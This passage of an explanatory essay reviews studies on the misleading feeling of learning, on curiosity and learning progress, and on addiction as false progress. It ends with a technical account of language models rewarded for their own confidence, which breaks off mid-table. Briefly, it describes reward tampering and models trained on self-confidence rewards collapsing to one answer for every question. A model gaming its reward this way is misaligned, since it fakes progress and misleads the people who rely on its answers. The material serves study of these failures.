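People treat ease as evidence about their own knowledge, as well as about pictures and songs. If a lecture is easy to follow, they may conclude that they have learned a lot from it. Psychologists call judgements about one's own knowledge metacognition, and experiments show that these judgements can be wrong in a consistent direction.

Cues such as a lecturer's smooth delivery can accidentally mislead people into feeling that they understand, and a writer or advertiser can design material to produce that feeling. Someone who sought the feeling for its own sake would most closely resemble an agent that games an intrinsic reward, but most of the evidence is about people who wanted to learn and misjudged whether they had.

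### Learning more and feeling it less

The clearest classroom evidence comes from *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019), a study of introductory physics courses at Harvard. The researchers randomly divided 149 students into two groups for two classes late in the term. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one group had a lecture and the other had an active class. The groups swapped for the second class, on fluids. Both groups received the same handouts and solutions. In the active class, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor solved it, while in the lecture they only watched the instructor solve it.

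After each class, the students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. To keep the tests fair, one researcher wrote them from a list of learning objectives without seeing the class materials. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) higher after the active classes but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If the scores and ratings follow bell curves, the average student in an active class did better on the test than about 68 per cent of those in the lecture, but rated her learning lower than about 71 per cent of them did.

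Deslauriers and colleagues then interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. In the surveys, students who rated the instructor as effective felt they had learned about half a standard deviation more. Once the researchers controlled for this rating, the type of class made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. They treat the rating as a measure of fluency, because students took effective teaching to mean clear, organised and smooth teaching. But students may rate an instructor highly because they think they have learned a lot, so the correlation doesn't show that smooth teaching made them feel they had learned more.

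Deslauriers and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory study by Carpenter and colleagues (2013) that comes closer to showing this because it varied only the delivery. People watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Those who saw the poor speaker expected to remember less, but both groups remembered the same amount.

The Harvard result is a difference between two teaching methods, so it doesn't mean that the individual students who felt they had learned most had learned least. Among students who already knew more physics, the feeling of learning matched the test scores more closely. The tests also came straight after class, so they don't measure what the students remembered later.

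Other studies have had mixed results. In a randomised trial in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions, the opposite of the Harvard result. One suggested reason is that medical students are more experienced and may judge their own learning better. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey with a result similar to Harvard's. In courses with a lot of group activity, 67.5 per cent of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in lecture-based courses, though the courses may have differed in other ways. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes* (Allen and Baughman, 2016), active learning was associated with greater knowledge and confidence, but only 39 students completed the questionnaire.

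Effort therefore doesn't always make people feel they are learning less. In a review of research on how people manage their own study, Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) conclude more cautiously that intuition appears to be an unreliable guide.

### Explanations and repetition

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a related mistake called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how a device works and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, because writing the explanation had exposed gaps they hadn't noticed. The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures and stories. People usually realise at once that they don't know a country's capital, but someone who can name the parts of a zip may feel that she understands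 it until she has to explain how the slider joins the teeth.

Repetition can similarly mislead people about whether a statement is true. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for repeated statements, true or false, but not for new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen notes that people are also more likely to believe a statement in a more legible font. Repetition and clear type both make a statement easier to process without making it more likely to be true.

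Ease of processing can still be a good guide to truth when people meet more true statements than false ones, as Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, whose work Nguyen summarises, calculated in 2010. If someone hears 800 true statements and 200 false ones, once each, a statement that later sounds familiar has a four in five chance of being true. But if advertisers repeat each false statement ten times, that person will hear falsehoods 2,000 times and truths only 800 times, and the false statements will sound most familiar.

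### Solved anagrams and truer claims

The sudden feeling of solving a puzzle can also affect what people believe. *Discovery Misattribution* (Dougal and Schooler, 2007) found that people who had just solved an anagram were more likely to think they had seen the word on an earlier list, even if they hadn't. *The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from memory to judgments of truth in an experiment with 300 people. Half the statements were false, according to Matthew Warren's account for the British Psychological Society. People solved about 60 per cent of the anagrams and reported an "aha" moment on 39 per cent of trials. Statements that came with an aha moment seemed truer to them, with an effect of 0.63 standard deviations.

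A larger follow-up, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), used claims that are hard to prove. People saw an incomplete claim, such as "Free will is a powerful ____", above the scrambled letters "oinliusl", and had 15 seconds to find the missing word, "illusion". They then rated the completed claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true) and reported whether they had experienced an aha moment. A comparison group rated the same claims without anagrams. The researchers recruited 1,500 people, then repeated the experiment with another 1,500. The table gives the average truth ratings.

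| Comparison | First sample | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| With anagrams / without | 6.62 / 5.75 | 6.81 / 6.22 |
| Anagram solved / unsolved | 7.06 / 6.45 | 7.09 / 6.69 |
| Aha moment / none | 7.21 / 6.35 | 7.34 / 6.52 |
| Aha moment / none, solved anagrams only | 7.28 / 6.29 | 7.29 / 6.45 |

People rated claims almost a full point higher after an aha moment, even though unscrambling the word "illusion" is no evidence about free will. The reported effect sizes were 0.23 and 0.25 standard deviations, well below the 0.63 in the earlier study. Claims with an anagram were also rated higher than claims without one, but this difference fell from 0.46 in the first sample to 0.29 in the repeat.

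Ease alone doesn't explain these results well, because an anagram makes a claim harder to read. The aha moment is more like a progress signal, since it comes when something difficult suddenly becomes easy. Unexpected ease might have the same effect, as in the theories described earlier that compare ease with expectation.

The experiment has some weaknesses. In the first sample, only 443 people remained in the anagram group, compared with 807 in the other, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who solved no anagrams or had no aha moments. They also couldn't randomly assign people to have aha moments. People may have had more of them with claims they already found convincing, although the most and least believed claims led to similar numbers of aha moments.

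A second experiment, with 1,564 recruits, tested whether timing mattered. When people solved the anagram while looking at the claim, the average rating was 6.94. When they solved it on its own and saw the claim ten seconds later, the rating was 5.98, about the same as when they rated the claims before solving anything. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the claim and the aha moment must occur together. But people in the delayed group also didn't fill in the missing word themselves, so the delay may not explain their lower rating.

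Some predictions failed in this experiment. Solving the anagram no longer significantly affected the ratings. Among correctly solved anagrams, aha moments were still associated with higher ratings when there was no delay, but the delay did not significantly change their effect. The analysis included only 676 recruits. The effect of an irrelevant aha moment therefore seems real but modest, and the experiments measured it only within seconds of the puzzle.

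### How reliable the feeling is

Some evidence suggests that people are usually right to trust these feelings. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2022), in *Insight with stumpers*, summarise studies with a range of puzzles in which people were more often correct when a solution came as an insight than when they worked it out with effort. In another study, people squeezed a device when they had an aha moment, and the harder they squeezed, the more likely they were to be right.

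The anagram experiments also support this reply. In the first sample of 2022, people had an aha moment on 36 per cent of trials and solved 37 per cent of the anagrams. Laukkonen and colleagues give solution rates of 23 per cent with an aha moment and 14 per cent without. These add up to 37, so they appear to be shares of all trials. If so, people solved about 64 per cent of the anagrams that gave them an aha moment and about 22 per cent of the others. The difference may be somewhat inflated, since people saw the answer before they reported how they had felt.

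The feeling was fairly good evidence about the anagram, but people also applied it to free will. The evidence that the feeling is accurate comes mostly from puzzles with a definite answer, which the solver can often check. We have much less reason to expect it to be as accurate about political theories or claims about human nature. Laukkonen and colleagues mention the mathematician John Nash, who said he took his ideas about supernatural beings seriously because they came to him in the same way as his mathematical ideas.

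An experimenter can make the feeling unreliable even for anagrams. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* describes two experiments in which people read words on a theme, then tried to solve anagrams that resembled a word related to the theme but had a different answer. For example, someone who has just read "nurse" and "hospital" might see "doctor" in letters that spell something else. The great majority of aha moments for these anagrams were false. They felt weaker than true ones, so the strength of the feeling still gave some indication of whether an answer was right.

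### Clarity as a reason to stop thinking

These experiments concern what people believe. Nguyen is more concerned with when they stop inquiring, and his argument has roughly five steps:

1. People have limited time and attention, so they need some way to decide when they have thought enough about a subject.
2. They often use a feeling of clarity for this. Confusion leads them to go on, and clarity leads them to stop.
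3. Clarity can occur without understanding. A person could be sure that she fully understood something only after a thorough investigation, which is what the shortcut is supposed to save her.
4. Someone can design ideas to feel clear by imitating what it is like to understand. The ideas should make scattered facts suddenly fit together, and should then make it easy to classify and explain new ones.
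5. Such ideas can therefore lead people to stop inquiring before they find the flaws.

A manipulator has an advantage at the fourth step, because he doesn't need to get anything right. A conspiracy theory can explain every political event, including those an honest theory has to leave unexplained. It can also predict that journalists will attack it. Each attack then seems to confirm the theory, and the ease of explaining the attack gives believers another feeling of clarity.

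Nguyen's other main example is institutional scores. At a university where he once worked, he entered his students' test results into a database that automatically updated the scores of his department and the whole university. It was easy to see how each number contributed to the next, but the numbers could not measure everything that makes an education good. The administrators needn't have intended to mislead anyone. Nguyen argues that a system can become seductive by accident, and may then survive partly because people find it clear.

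The second step, that a feeling of clarity makes people stop looking for information, needs the most support. Nguyen calls it a supposition and asks for more empirical research. The studies of repetition and clear type show that people more readily accept statements that are easy to process, but not that they then stop looking for information. A more direct test would be to give two groups different explanations that are equally accurate, but one of which feels clearer, and count how many further sources each group chooses to read.

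Many conspiracy theorists also seem to inquire a lot. Followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, searched the news for hidden clues. Nguyen could answer that they had stopped questioning the theory itself, while they kept finding new things for it to explain. That seems plausible, but it means feelings of clarity can also keep people searching.

As a defence, Nguyen suggests that people learn to distrust ideas that feel too clear, just as many have learned to distrust food that tastes too good. But good explanations often feel clear too. Newton's law of gravity explains a great deal with little effort, and it would be a mistake to distrust it for that reason. Suspicion is therefore only a reason to look for a test that doesn't depend on the feeling of clarity.

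### Practising with a chatbot

An AI assistant can make schoolwork feel easier while leaving pupils less able to do it themselves. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the set-up. In autumn 2023, pupils in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers. All pupils then took a test without an assistant.

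Pupils with GPT Base solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the unaided group, and those with GPT Tutor solved 127 per cent more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. But on the test, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent worse than the unaided group, while the GPT Tutor group did no better or worse. Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm to pupils using GPT Base as a "crutch".

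The pupils also misjudged how well they had done. In surveys accompanying the experiment, those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the test than they had. Withholding the answers thus prevented the harm to learning, but pupils still misjudged their progress. The experiment used GPT-4 and covered only a few weeks' material, so newer assistants may have different effects.

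If the school had rewarded progress in practice scores, GPT Tutor would have looked like a great success. The final test was closer to a sealed test, because pupils could not use the assistant to raise their scores. Pupils can test themselves in a similar way. *Improving Metacognition in the Classroom* recommends "wait-generate-validate" strategies, in which a student waits a while, tries to produce an answer and then checks it. This can expose gaps that reading a clear explanation does not.

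### Wanting the feeling itself

In most of these studies, people had no reason to deceive themselves. The Harvard students said they would like all their physics classes to be lectures, but they also believed they learned more from lectures. When the researchers showed the results to the 17 students they interviewed, 14 said they would change how they studied. This suggests that they wanted to learn and had misread a cue, though they may not have followed through.

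In another course, an instructor began the term with a 20-minute talk on how smooth teaching can mislead. By the end of the term, over 65 per cent of students said their opinion of active learning had improved, and 75 per cent said the talk had helped. The course had no comparison group, so some of this change may have come from taking the classes.

People may want the feeling of understanding for its own sake. In 1998, the psychologist Alison Gopnik compared the pleasure of explanation to an orgasm. In her account, evolution made explanation pleasant so that people would look for accurate theories of the world, just as it made sex pleasant so that they would reproduce. In both cases, the pleasure can occur without the result. In the terms used for artificial agents, the feeling is a proxy for the intended goal of accurate theories.

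The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is too vulnerable to bias to count for much in science, which should judge explanations by whether they lead to good predictions. Both views could be right, since the pleasure of understanding may motivate people to look for explanations and still be a poor sign that they have found one. Nguyen accepts Trout's advice for science but thinks that people can't test everything in daily life, and so must rely on the feeling to some extent.

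The closest thing to evidence that people seek the feeling of understanding comes from believers' own accounts. Nguyen quotes a flat-Earth theorist who said the theory made life and the universe feel "more manageable". That describes a benefit of believing the theory, but the man presumably also thinks it is true. Stronger evidence would be people who kept returning to an explanation they knew was worthless because they enjoyed how clear it felt.

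## Human curiosity and the pull of progress

Curiosity starts an inquiry, and the feeling of understanding comes at the end. Psychologists have several accounts of what makes people curious. These accounts differ on whether people are guided by their learning progress, as some artificial agents are, and each suggests a different way to exploit curiosity.

### Four accounts of curiosity

In 1994 George Loewenstein described curiosity as a response to an information gap, the difference between what a person knows and wants to know. According to *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity* (2026), the gap is uncomfortable and closing it is pleasant. For example, someone who has heard all but the last line of a joke feels this gap.

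In a second account, people are drawn to things of intermediate complexity. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed sequences of events to infants aged seven and eight months, and measured each event's complexity by how surprising it would be to an ideal learner. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising.

Janet Metcalfe and Nate Kornell proposed in 2005 that people prefer material in their "region of proximal learning". In this account, which *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) summarises, people are curious when they feel they are on the verge of learning something. The learning-progress account instead ties curiosity to how fast a person's predictions or skills are improving.

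The four accounts often make the same predictions, because a half-known subject has noticeable gaps, is moderately difficult and is easy to improve at. Their predictions differ for a chess player whose success rate on puzzles at one level has stayed at 70 per cent for a year. The puzzles are still moderately difficult, and each unsolved one opens a gap, but she is making no progress. They are in her region of proximal learning only if she feels that she is about to improve.

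Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, compare seven theories and argue that people prefer half-known subjects because this helps them learn as much as possible in limited time. One of the theories defines the value of a person's knowledge as

V = Σ p_i c_i

where p_i is the probability that she will meet thing i in future and c_i is her confidence that she can respond to it correctly. Suppose three subjects are equally likely to come up. An hour's study would raise her confidence from 0.05 to 0.10 in the first, from 0.40 to 0.60 in the second and from 0.95 to 0.97 in the third. She should study the second, which is also the one with the most learning progress.

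This result depends on learning being slow at first, then fast, then slow again. If the first hour on any subject taught the most, the best choice would be the least familiar subject. A preference for half-known subjects also doesn't prove that people measure their progress. Someone who felt uneasy about gaps in subjects she half knew would often study where progress was fastest.

### A free choice that included noise

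Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested the learning-progress account by letting people choose what to learn. They recruited 400 people online, paid each of them $1 regardless of performance, and analysed the results of 382. The task was to guess which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. There were four families of monsters:

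- In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, which determined the food.
- In the next, they differed in two features, but only one mattered.
- In the hardest learnable family, the food depended on both features.
- In the last family, the computer chose the food at random each time, so there was nothing to learn.

After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, each participant made 250 more on whichever families they liked, with immediate feedback. The researchers asked 196 people to learn as much as they could about all four families and told them they would be tested. They let the other 186 choose as they wished. The table shows how each group divided its free guesses.

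| Family | Preparing for a test | Free to play |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Two features, one relevant | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two relevant features | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

On average, about 72 of the 196 people preparing for the test were guessing about random monsters at any given moment, compared with about 44 of the 186 who were free to play. Nobody had told them that this family was unlearnable. Since the test would cover all four families, a low success rate looked like a reason to practise. The outside goal therefore made the random monsters more attractive, but it also helped people learn. In the test group, 88 people mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 in the other group.

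Ten and colleagues then tried to predict each choice from the person's recent results. They gave family i the value

U_i = w_PC × PC_i + w_LP × LP_i

where PC is the share of correct answers in the last 15 guesses. LP, or learning progress, is the absolute difference between the success rate in the first ten of those guesses and in the last nine. The weights w_PC and w_LP show how much each quantity influenced that person, and families with a higher value were more likely choices.

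The researchers compared this model with versions that used only success rate or only progress, and with random choice. They scored each model with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The full model had an average AIC of 492, compared with 693 for random choice. It fit best for 71 per cent of people in the test group and 74 per cent in the other group, excluding the 17 people who mastered nothing.

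The weights support a weaker conclusion than the study's title suggests. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on success rate was −0.23 in the test group, which preferred families it often got wrong, and 0.26 in the other group. The average weight on progress was only 0.06 and 0.08 respectively, with a standard deviation of about 0.63 in each group. Many people must therefore have had negative weights on progress, meaning they favoured families where their results were not changing. Progress helps predict individuals' choices, but people as a group showed little tendency to seek it.

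People who sought progress learned more. Ten and colleagues found that 64 per cent of people whose choices mainly followed progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly chose whatever they got wrong. After about 80 free guesses, the people who followed their errors increasingly chose the random family over the hardest learnable one. This fits the theory that a progress signal protects learners from noise. But the researchers grouped people by the choices they had made, and someone who was good at the hardest learnable family would also have seen more progress on it.

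Like the absolute measures used for artificial agents, this measure also counts luck as progress. Someone guessing about random monsters would show about 14 percentage points of progress on average, and none on a family she had completely mastered. If people follow progress and still avoid noise, they probably measure progress in a better way.

### Evidence from children and other adults

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let adults explore several environments where events followed noisy but learnable patterns. People were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more progress there. When they left, they tended to choose an environment that looked new or where they expected to make progress.

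In a touchscreen game, 102 four-year-olds guessed where characters were hiding and could switch to a new character whenever they liked. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* that the children preferred activities with more novelty and more progress. Children who were more interested in progress learned better. Because the characters followed learnable patterns, the game tested whether children follow progress more than whether they can resist pure noise.

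Infants might need similar protection. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (2025) points out that infants who attended only to surprising events could get stuck on something random, such as the pattern of raindrops.

These studies don't settle how people treat a loss of skill. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) criticise Poli and colleagues' formula for leaving out absolute values, and argue that new experiments are needed to distinguish the versions. As with artificial agents, absolute progress could usefully send a person back to neglected subjects. But if she enjoyed absolute progress as a reward, she would benefit from forgetting, and nobody seems to forget things for that reason.

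Another recent result fits poorly with the learning-progress account. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that the effort people expect an answer to take has no effect on how curious they are about it. If curiosity depended on the rate of progress, an answer that took twice as long would offer half as much progress per minute and should arouse less curiosity. The result fits the information-gap account better, because the gap is the same size however long it takes to close.

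### Paying for useless answers

An information gap can make people risk pain for answers that are no use to them. In *The Pandora Effect*, Hsee and Ruan (2016) tested this with pens, some of which gave an electric shock. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes how 54 students could click the pens while they waited for what they thought was the real experiment. Some students knew that their five red pens gave shocks and their five green pens didn't. They clicked about two red pens and one green one. Others had ten yellow pens and knew only that some gave shocks. They clicked about five.

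The extra clicks may not have given students many more shocks. If half the yellow pens had batteries, five clicks would give about 2.5 shocks, compared with two from the red pens. Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* discusses a simpler explanation for the extra clicks, which is that students may have wanted to try one pen of each kind. That would take two clicks if the pens were labelled, but an average of about 2.7 if they weren't. Hsee and Ruan therefore ran a second study in which students saw ten pens of each colour and again clicked more of the uncertain ones.

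A third study used 48 buttons that played either running water or nails on a chalkboard. People clicked about 39 buttons when most were marked "?" and about 28 when most were labelled with their sound. Those who clicked more felt worse afterwards. Each "?" had an equal chance of playing either sound, so people couldn't get better at predicting them. The extra clicking is therefore hard to explain by learning progress, and is close to a human version of the noisy television. But most of the clicking can't have come from uncertainty, since people still clicked about 28 buttons when they mostly knew what they would hear.

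*Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020) compared curiosity with hunger. As Warren explains, hungry volunteers saw either a magic trick or a picture of food, then a lottery wheel that showed the odds of a gamble. Winning increased their chance of learning how the trick worked or eating the food, while losing increased their chance of an electric shock. People were willing to risk a shock for either reward. Both kinds of decision involved activity in the striatum, a part of the brain that helps process rewards.

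People may strongly want an answer without enjoying it, so activity in the brain's reward circuitry doesn't show that satisfying curiosity is pleasant. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* (2020) found such activity when people chose to see images of death and violence, but no corresponding difference when they viewed them. The researchers warn against concluding that even the choice was rewarding, because these regions are involved in many processes. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly strong urge to find out what would have happened after a different choice, even though the answer can bring regret.

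Whether these cases count as gaming depends on what curiosity is for. If its function is to gather useful knowledge, the students with the pens satisfied their curiosity without serving that function. But a general drive to resolve uncertainty could still be useful if most answers take little effort to get and some are valuable. The experiments show that the drive can be misdirected, though the harm in these cases was a few mild shocks or unpleasant sounds.

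### Headlines and games

A headline such as "You'll never guess what this actor did next" creates an information gap, and the publisher gets the click even if the article never says what the actor did. A reader whose curiosity depended on learning progress would soon notice that such articles taught her nothing and stop opening them. If her curiosity depended on information gaps instead, she could fall for the next headline too, because it opens a new gap.

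The pen experiments make it plausible that such headlines work, but they didn't test headlines. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* (2021) provides some indirect evidence. People rated their curiosity about lotteries, and they were more curious when the outcome was more uncertain, and just as curious when they knew they wouldn't see it. So a gap in knowledge can arouse curiosity even when people don't expect an answer. But rating one's curiosity takes almost no effort, and people might still learn not to click on such headlines.

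Games can offer real progress, because players get better at them, but they can also offer progress that requires no learning. A character who gains a level becomes stronger even if the player's skill stays the same. The game can then introduce slightly stronger enemies, and the player can keep leveling up for as long as the designer keeps adding levels.

The designer also controls the pace, and Looks expects people to welcome this because they pace themselves badly. His example is a complex painting, which viewers understand by looking at one part after another. Left to themselves, they will look first at whatever is quickest to understand, which spoils some of the later pleasure. A game that unlocks one chapter a day prevents players from making the same mistake. Paying for this control can therefore be sensible, as long as the designer sets the pace for the player's enjoyment. A designer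 who earns money from each visit may prefer a pace that keeps players coming back.

In *Digital Being*, White, Clark and Miller (2024) apply a similar argument to social media. Points and "likes" turn a conversation into a game with a score. Users can see from a notification that something has arrived but not what it is, and swiping down to refresh a feed resembles pulling the arm of a slot machine. In both cases, uncertainty makes people anticipate a reward. White and colleagues cite gambling research in which the dopamine response was strongest during anticipation.

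White and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence of harm is weak. They mention a 2015 review that found symptoms of addiction in roughly 10 per cent of social media users, but also researchers who deny that internet addiction exists. A 2020 review by Amy Orben found that links between social media and poor well-being were very small, and she and others judged much of the research to be poor. White and colleagues say they aim to explain how such harms could arise, without assuming that they do.

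### Addiction as false progress

The most ambitious theory of this kind says that addictive drugs deceive the brain about how well it is doing. Miller, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2020), in *Embodying addiction*, start from the idea that falling prediction errors feel good. They add that these feelings determine how much the brain trusts its predictions. With White and colleagues' explanation of the details, the theory has five steps:

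1. The brain expects each course of action to reduce its prediction errors at a certain rate.
2. If errors fall faster than expected, the person feels good, and the brain becomes more confident in that course of action. If they fall more slowly, she feels bad and the brain becomes less confident.
3. A drug produces the same feedback as a rapid fall in errors, although the person's situation has not improved.
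4. The brain therefore becomes more confident in taking the drug, and she neglects other ways of dealing with her life.
5. She arranges her surroundings around the drug and becomes skilled at living as an addict, while becoming less able to cope when anything else changes.

Suppose a person expects her errors to fall by 3 units an hour. If they fall by only 2, she feels worse, even though she is making progress. *Learning to attenuate myself* (2026) similarly suggests that scratching an itch gives little pleasure if the relief is completely expected.

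Taking the drug resembles reward tampering in artificial agents, because it changes the signal without any of the learning the signal is supposed to track. Miller and colleagues locate the harm in the addict's whole way of life and reject the view that addiction is a brain disease. Someone in a hostile environment may find the false feedback comforting because few other activities offer her any progress.

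The usual explanation of addiction relies on reward prediction error, which measures how much better a result was than expected, and doesn't mention progress. In Miller and colleagues' theory, by contrast, a prediction error is any mismatch between what the brain expects and what it senses. MindLAB Neuroscience's *How Reward Prediction Errors Reprogram Your Brain’s Value System* summarises a well-known version of the usual explanation, which A. David Redish proposed in 2004. In his account, food that is better than expected produces a positive error, which fades as the brain learns what to expect. A drug produces a surge of dopamine that the brain can't learn to predict, so the error stays positive and the drug's estimated value keeps rising.

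For example, suppose the brain corrects its estimate by half the error each time. Its estimate of a meal worth 10 rises from 0 to 5, then to 7.5 and 8.75, and never passes 10. If a drug always produces an error of at least 2, its estimated value rises by at least 1 with every dose, without limit.

Some experimental evidence supports explanations based on learned rewards and habits. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes a study in which people learned which responses led to rewards before some of those rewards lost their value. Everyone responded more for the rewards that still had value, but the difference was smaller among people addicted to cocaine, which suggests that habit had more control over their behaviour. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* (2023) poses a problem for Redish's version because it describes the error signal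 in addiction as blunted, with weaker pleasure leading people to take more of the drug.

A permanent error caused by a drug also can't explain addiction to gambling or gaming, which involve no drug. Kato (2023) calls the similarity between behavioural and drug addictions an unsolved problem. Miller and colleagues' theory could explain both, because anything that appears to reduce errors quickly could have the same effect as a drug. But ordinary reward learning can also explain the similarity. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021) simulates a person whose brain has learned from long habit to assume that she will always go on to take the reward. When she starts to resist, this assumption is wrong, and giving in then produces a large positive error.

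*Embodying addiction* presents a theory but no experiment that distinguishes it from these rivals. White and colleagues accept that simpler reward-learning models reach some of the same conclusions, though they consider their own more detailed and unified. A direct test would keep the reward the same and vary how fast people's prediction errors fell. If the theory is right, people should become more attached to the activity where errors fall faster than expected, and this should predict who becomes addicted. Without such a result, the ordinary explanation has stronger evidence, and the idea of false progress is a plausible addition to it.

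### What limits the pull

Boredom should limit how long any one source of progress can hold people. The best support comes from studies by Poli and colleagues, in which adults tended to leave an environment when they were making little progress there. This limit protects people better from a fixed puzzle than from a game or feed whose designer keeps adding material. Boredom can also drive people towards useless experiences. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022), 88.6 per cent of people left alone to think gave themselves an unpleasant electric shock. They chose the medium shock least often, and it was the one they had already felt. Self-shocking was associated with higher ratings of boredom, so boredom may have made them curious about the other shocks.

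Competing needs obviously limit curiosity, but most of these experiments gave people few alternatives. The students with the pens were waiting with little else to do, and the people guessing about monsters had to complete all 250 guesses. *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* (2023) shows why such competition is hard to measure. In its simulations, one option never gave a reward and the other gave one half the time. An agent that sought only reward preferred the second option, and so did an agent that sought only information, because that option's outcome was more uncertain.

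Thinking ahead can also protect people from their own curiosity. Hsee and Ruan showed people blurred pictures of insects such as cockroaches and let them click to see each one clearly. Those first asked to predict how they would feel about their choice clicked on fewer pictures and were happier overall. A short online experiment can't show whether this would work for someone who opens a feed fifty times a day.

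Outside checks seem to work even against addictive drugs, at least for some people. Holton and Berridge (2014) observe that anaesthetists and airline pilots are remarkably good at giving up drugs once they have been caught and face frequent random tests, with dismissal if they fail. A drug test works like a sealed test, because feeling better can't change the result. But these people have valuable careers to lose, and they may also have more help than most. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* describes psychosocial therapies for addiction as only modestly effective on average. These include contingency management, which rewards people for verified abstinence.

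## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Developers often use reinforcement learning with an answer key to teach a model to solve problems. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program rewards the attempts whose final answer matches the key. But answer keys are expensive, and many questions have none. In 2025 several groups instead computed the reward from the model's own probabilities or answers, which is called reinforcement learning from internal feedback.

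These rewards are level signals because they depend on the model's current confidence, not on how much it has changed. Unlike most curiosity rewards, they favour certainty over surprise. Training on them often raised test scores about as much as training with an answer key, but in some longer runs the model ended up giving the same answer to every question.

### Three measures of confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, present a method called Intuitor. Its only reward is self-certainty:

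self-certainty = (1/T) Σ_t KL(U ‖ p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the model's answer, p_t is the set of probabilities the model gave for token t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is zero if every p_t equals U, and it rises as the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward low entropy instead. Their method, RENT, uses

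r = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

where v runs over the vocabulary. This is the average entropy with a minus sign, so the highest possible reward is zero, which the model earns by being certain of every token.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
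| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.84 | 1.14 |

The entropy reward is highest for the second row, where one token is much more likely than any other, while self-certainty is highest for the third, where two tokens are about equally likely and the others have almost no probability.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, ignore the probabilities and hold a vote. The model answers the same question 64 times, and the reward is

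r_i = 1 if answer i matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. Voting requires short answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't suit essays.

All three groups used the same kind of update, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer i gets a reward u_i and an advantage

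A_i = (u_i − mean of u) / (standard deviation of u)

The update makes an answer's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Zhao and colleagues also penalise large departures from the original model. Subtracting the mean compares answers from the same point in training, not the current model with an earlier version, so the reward still doesn't measure progress.

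### How a shared wrong answer wins

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and the model's four attempts give 15, 15, 12 and 9.

| Answer | Majority reward | Advantage | Reward with an answer key | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1.73 |
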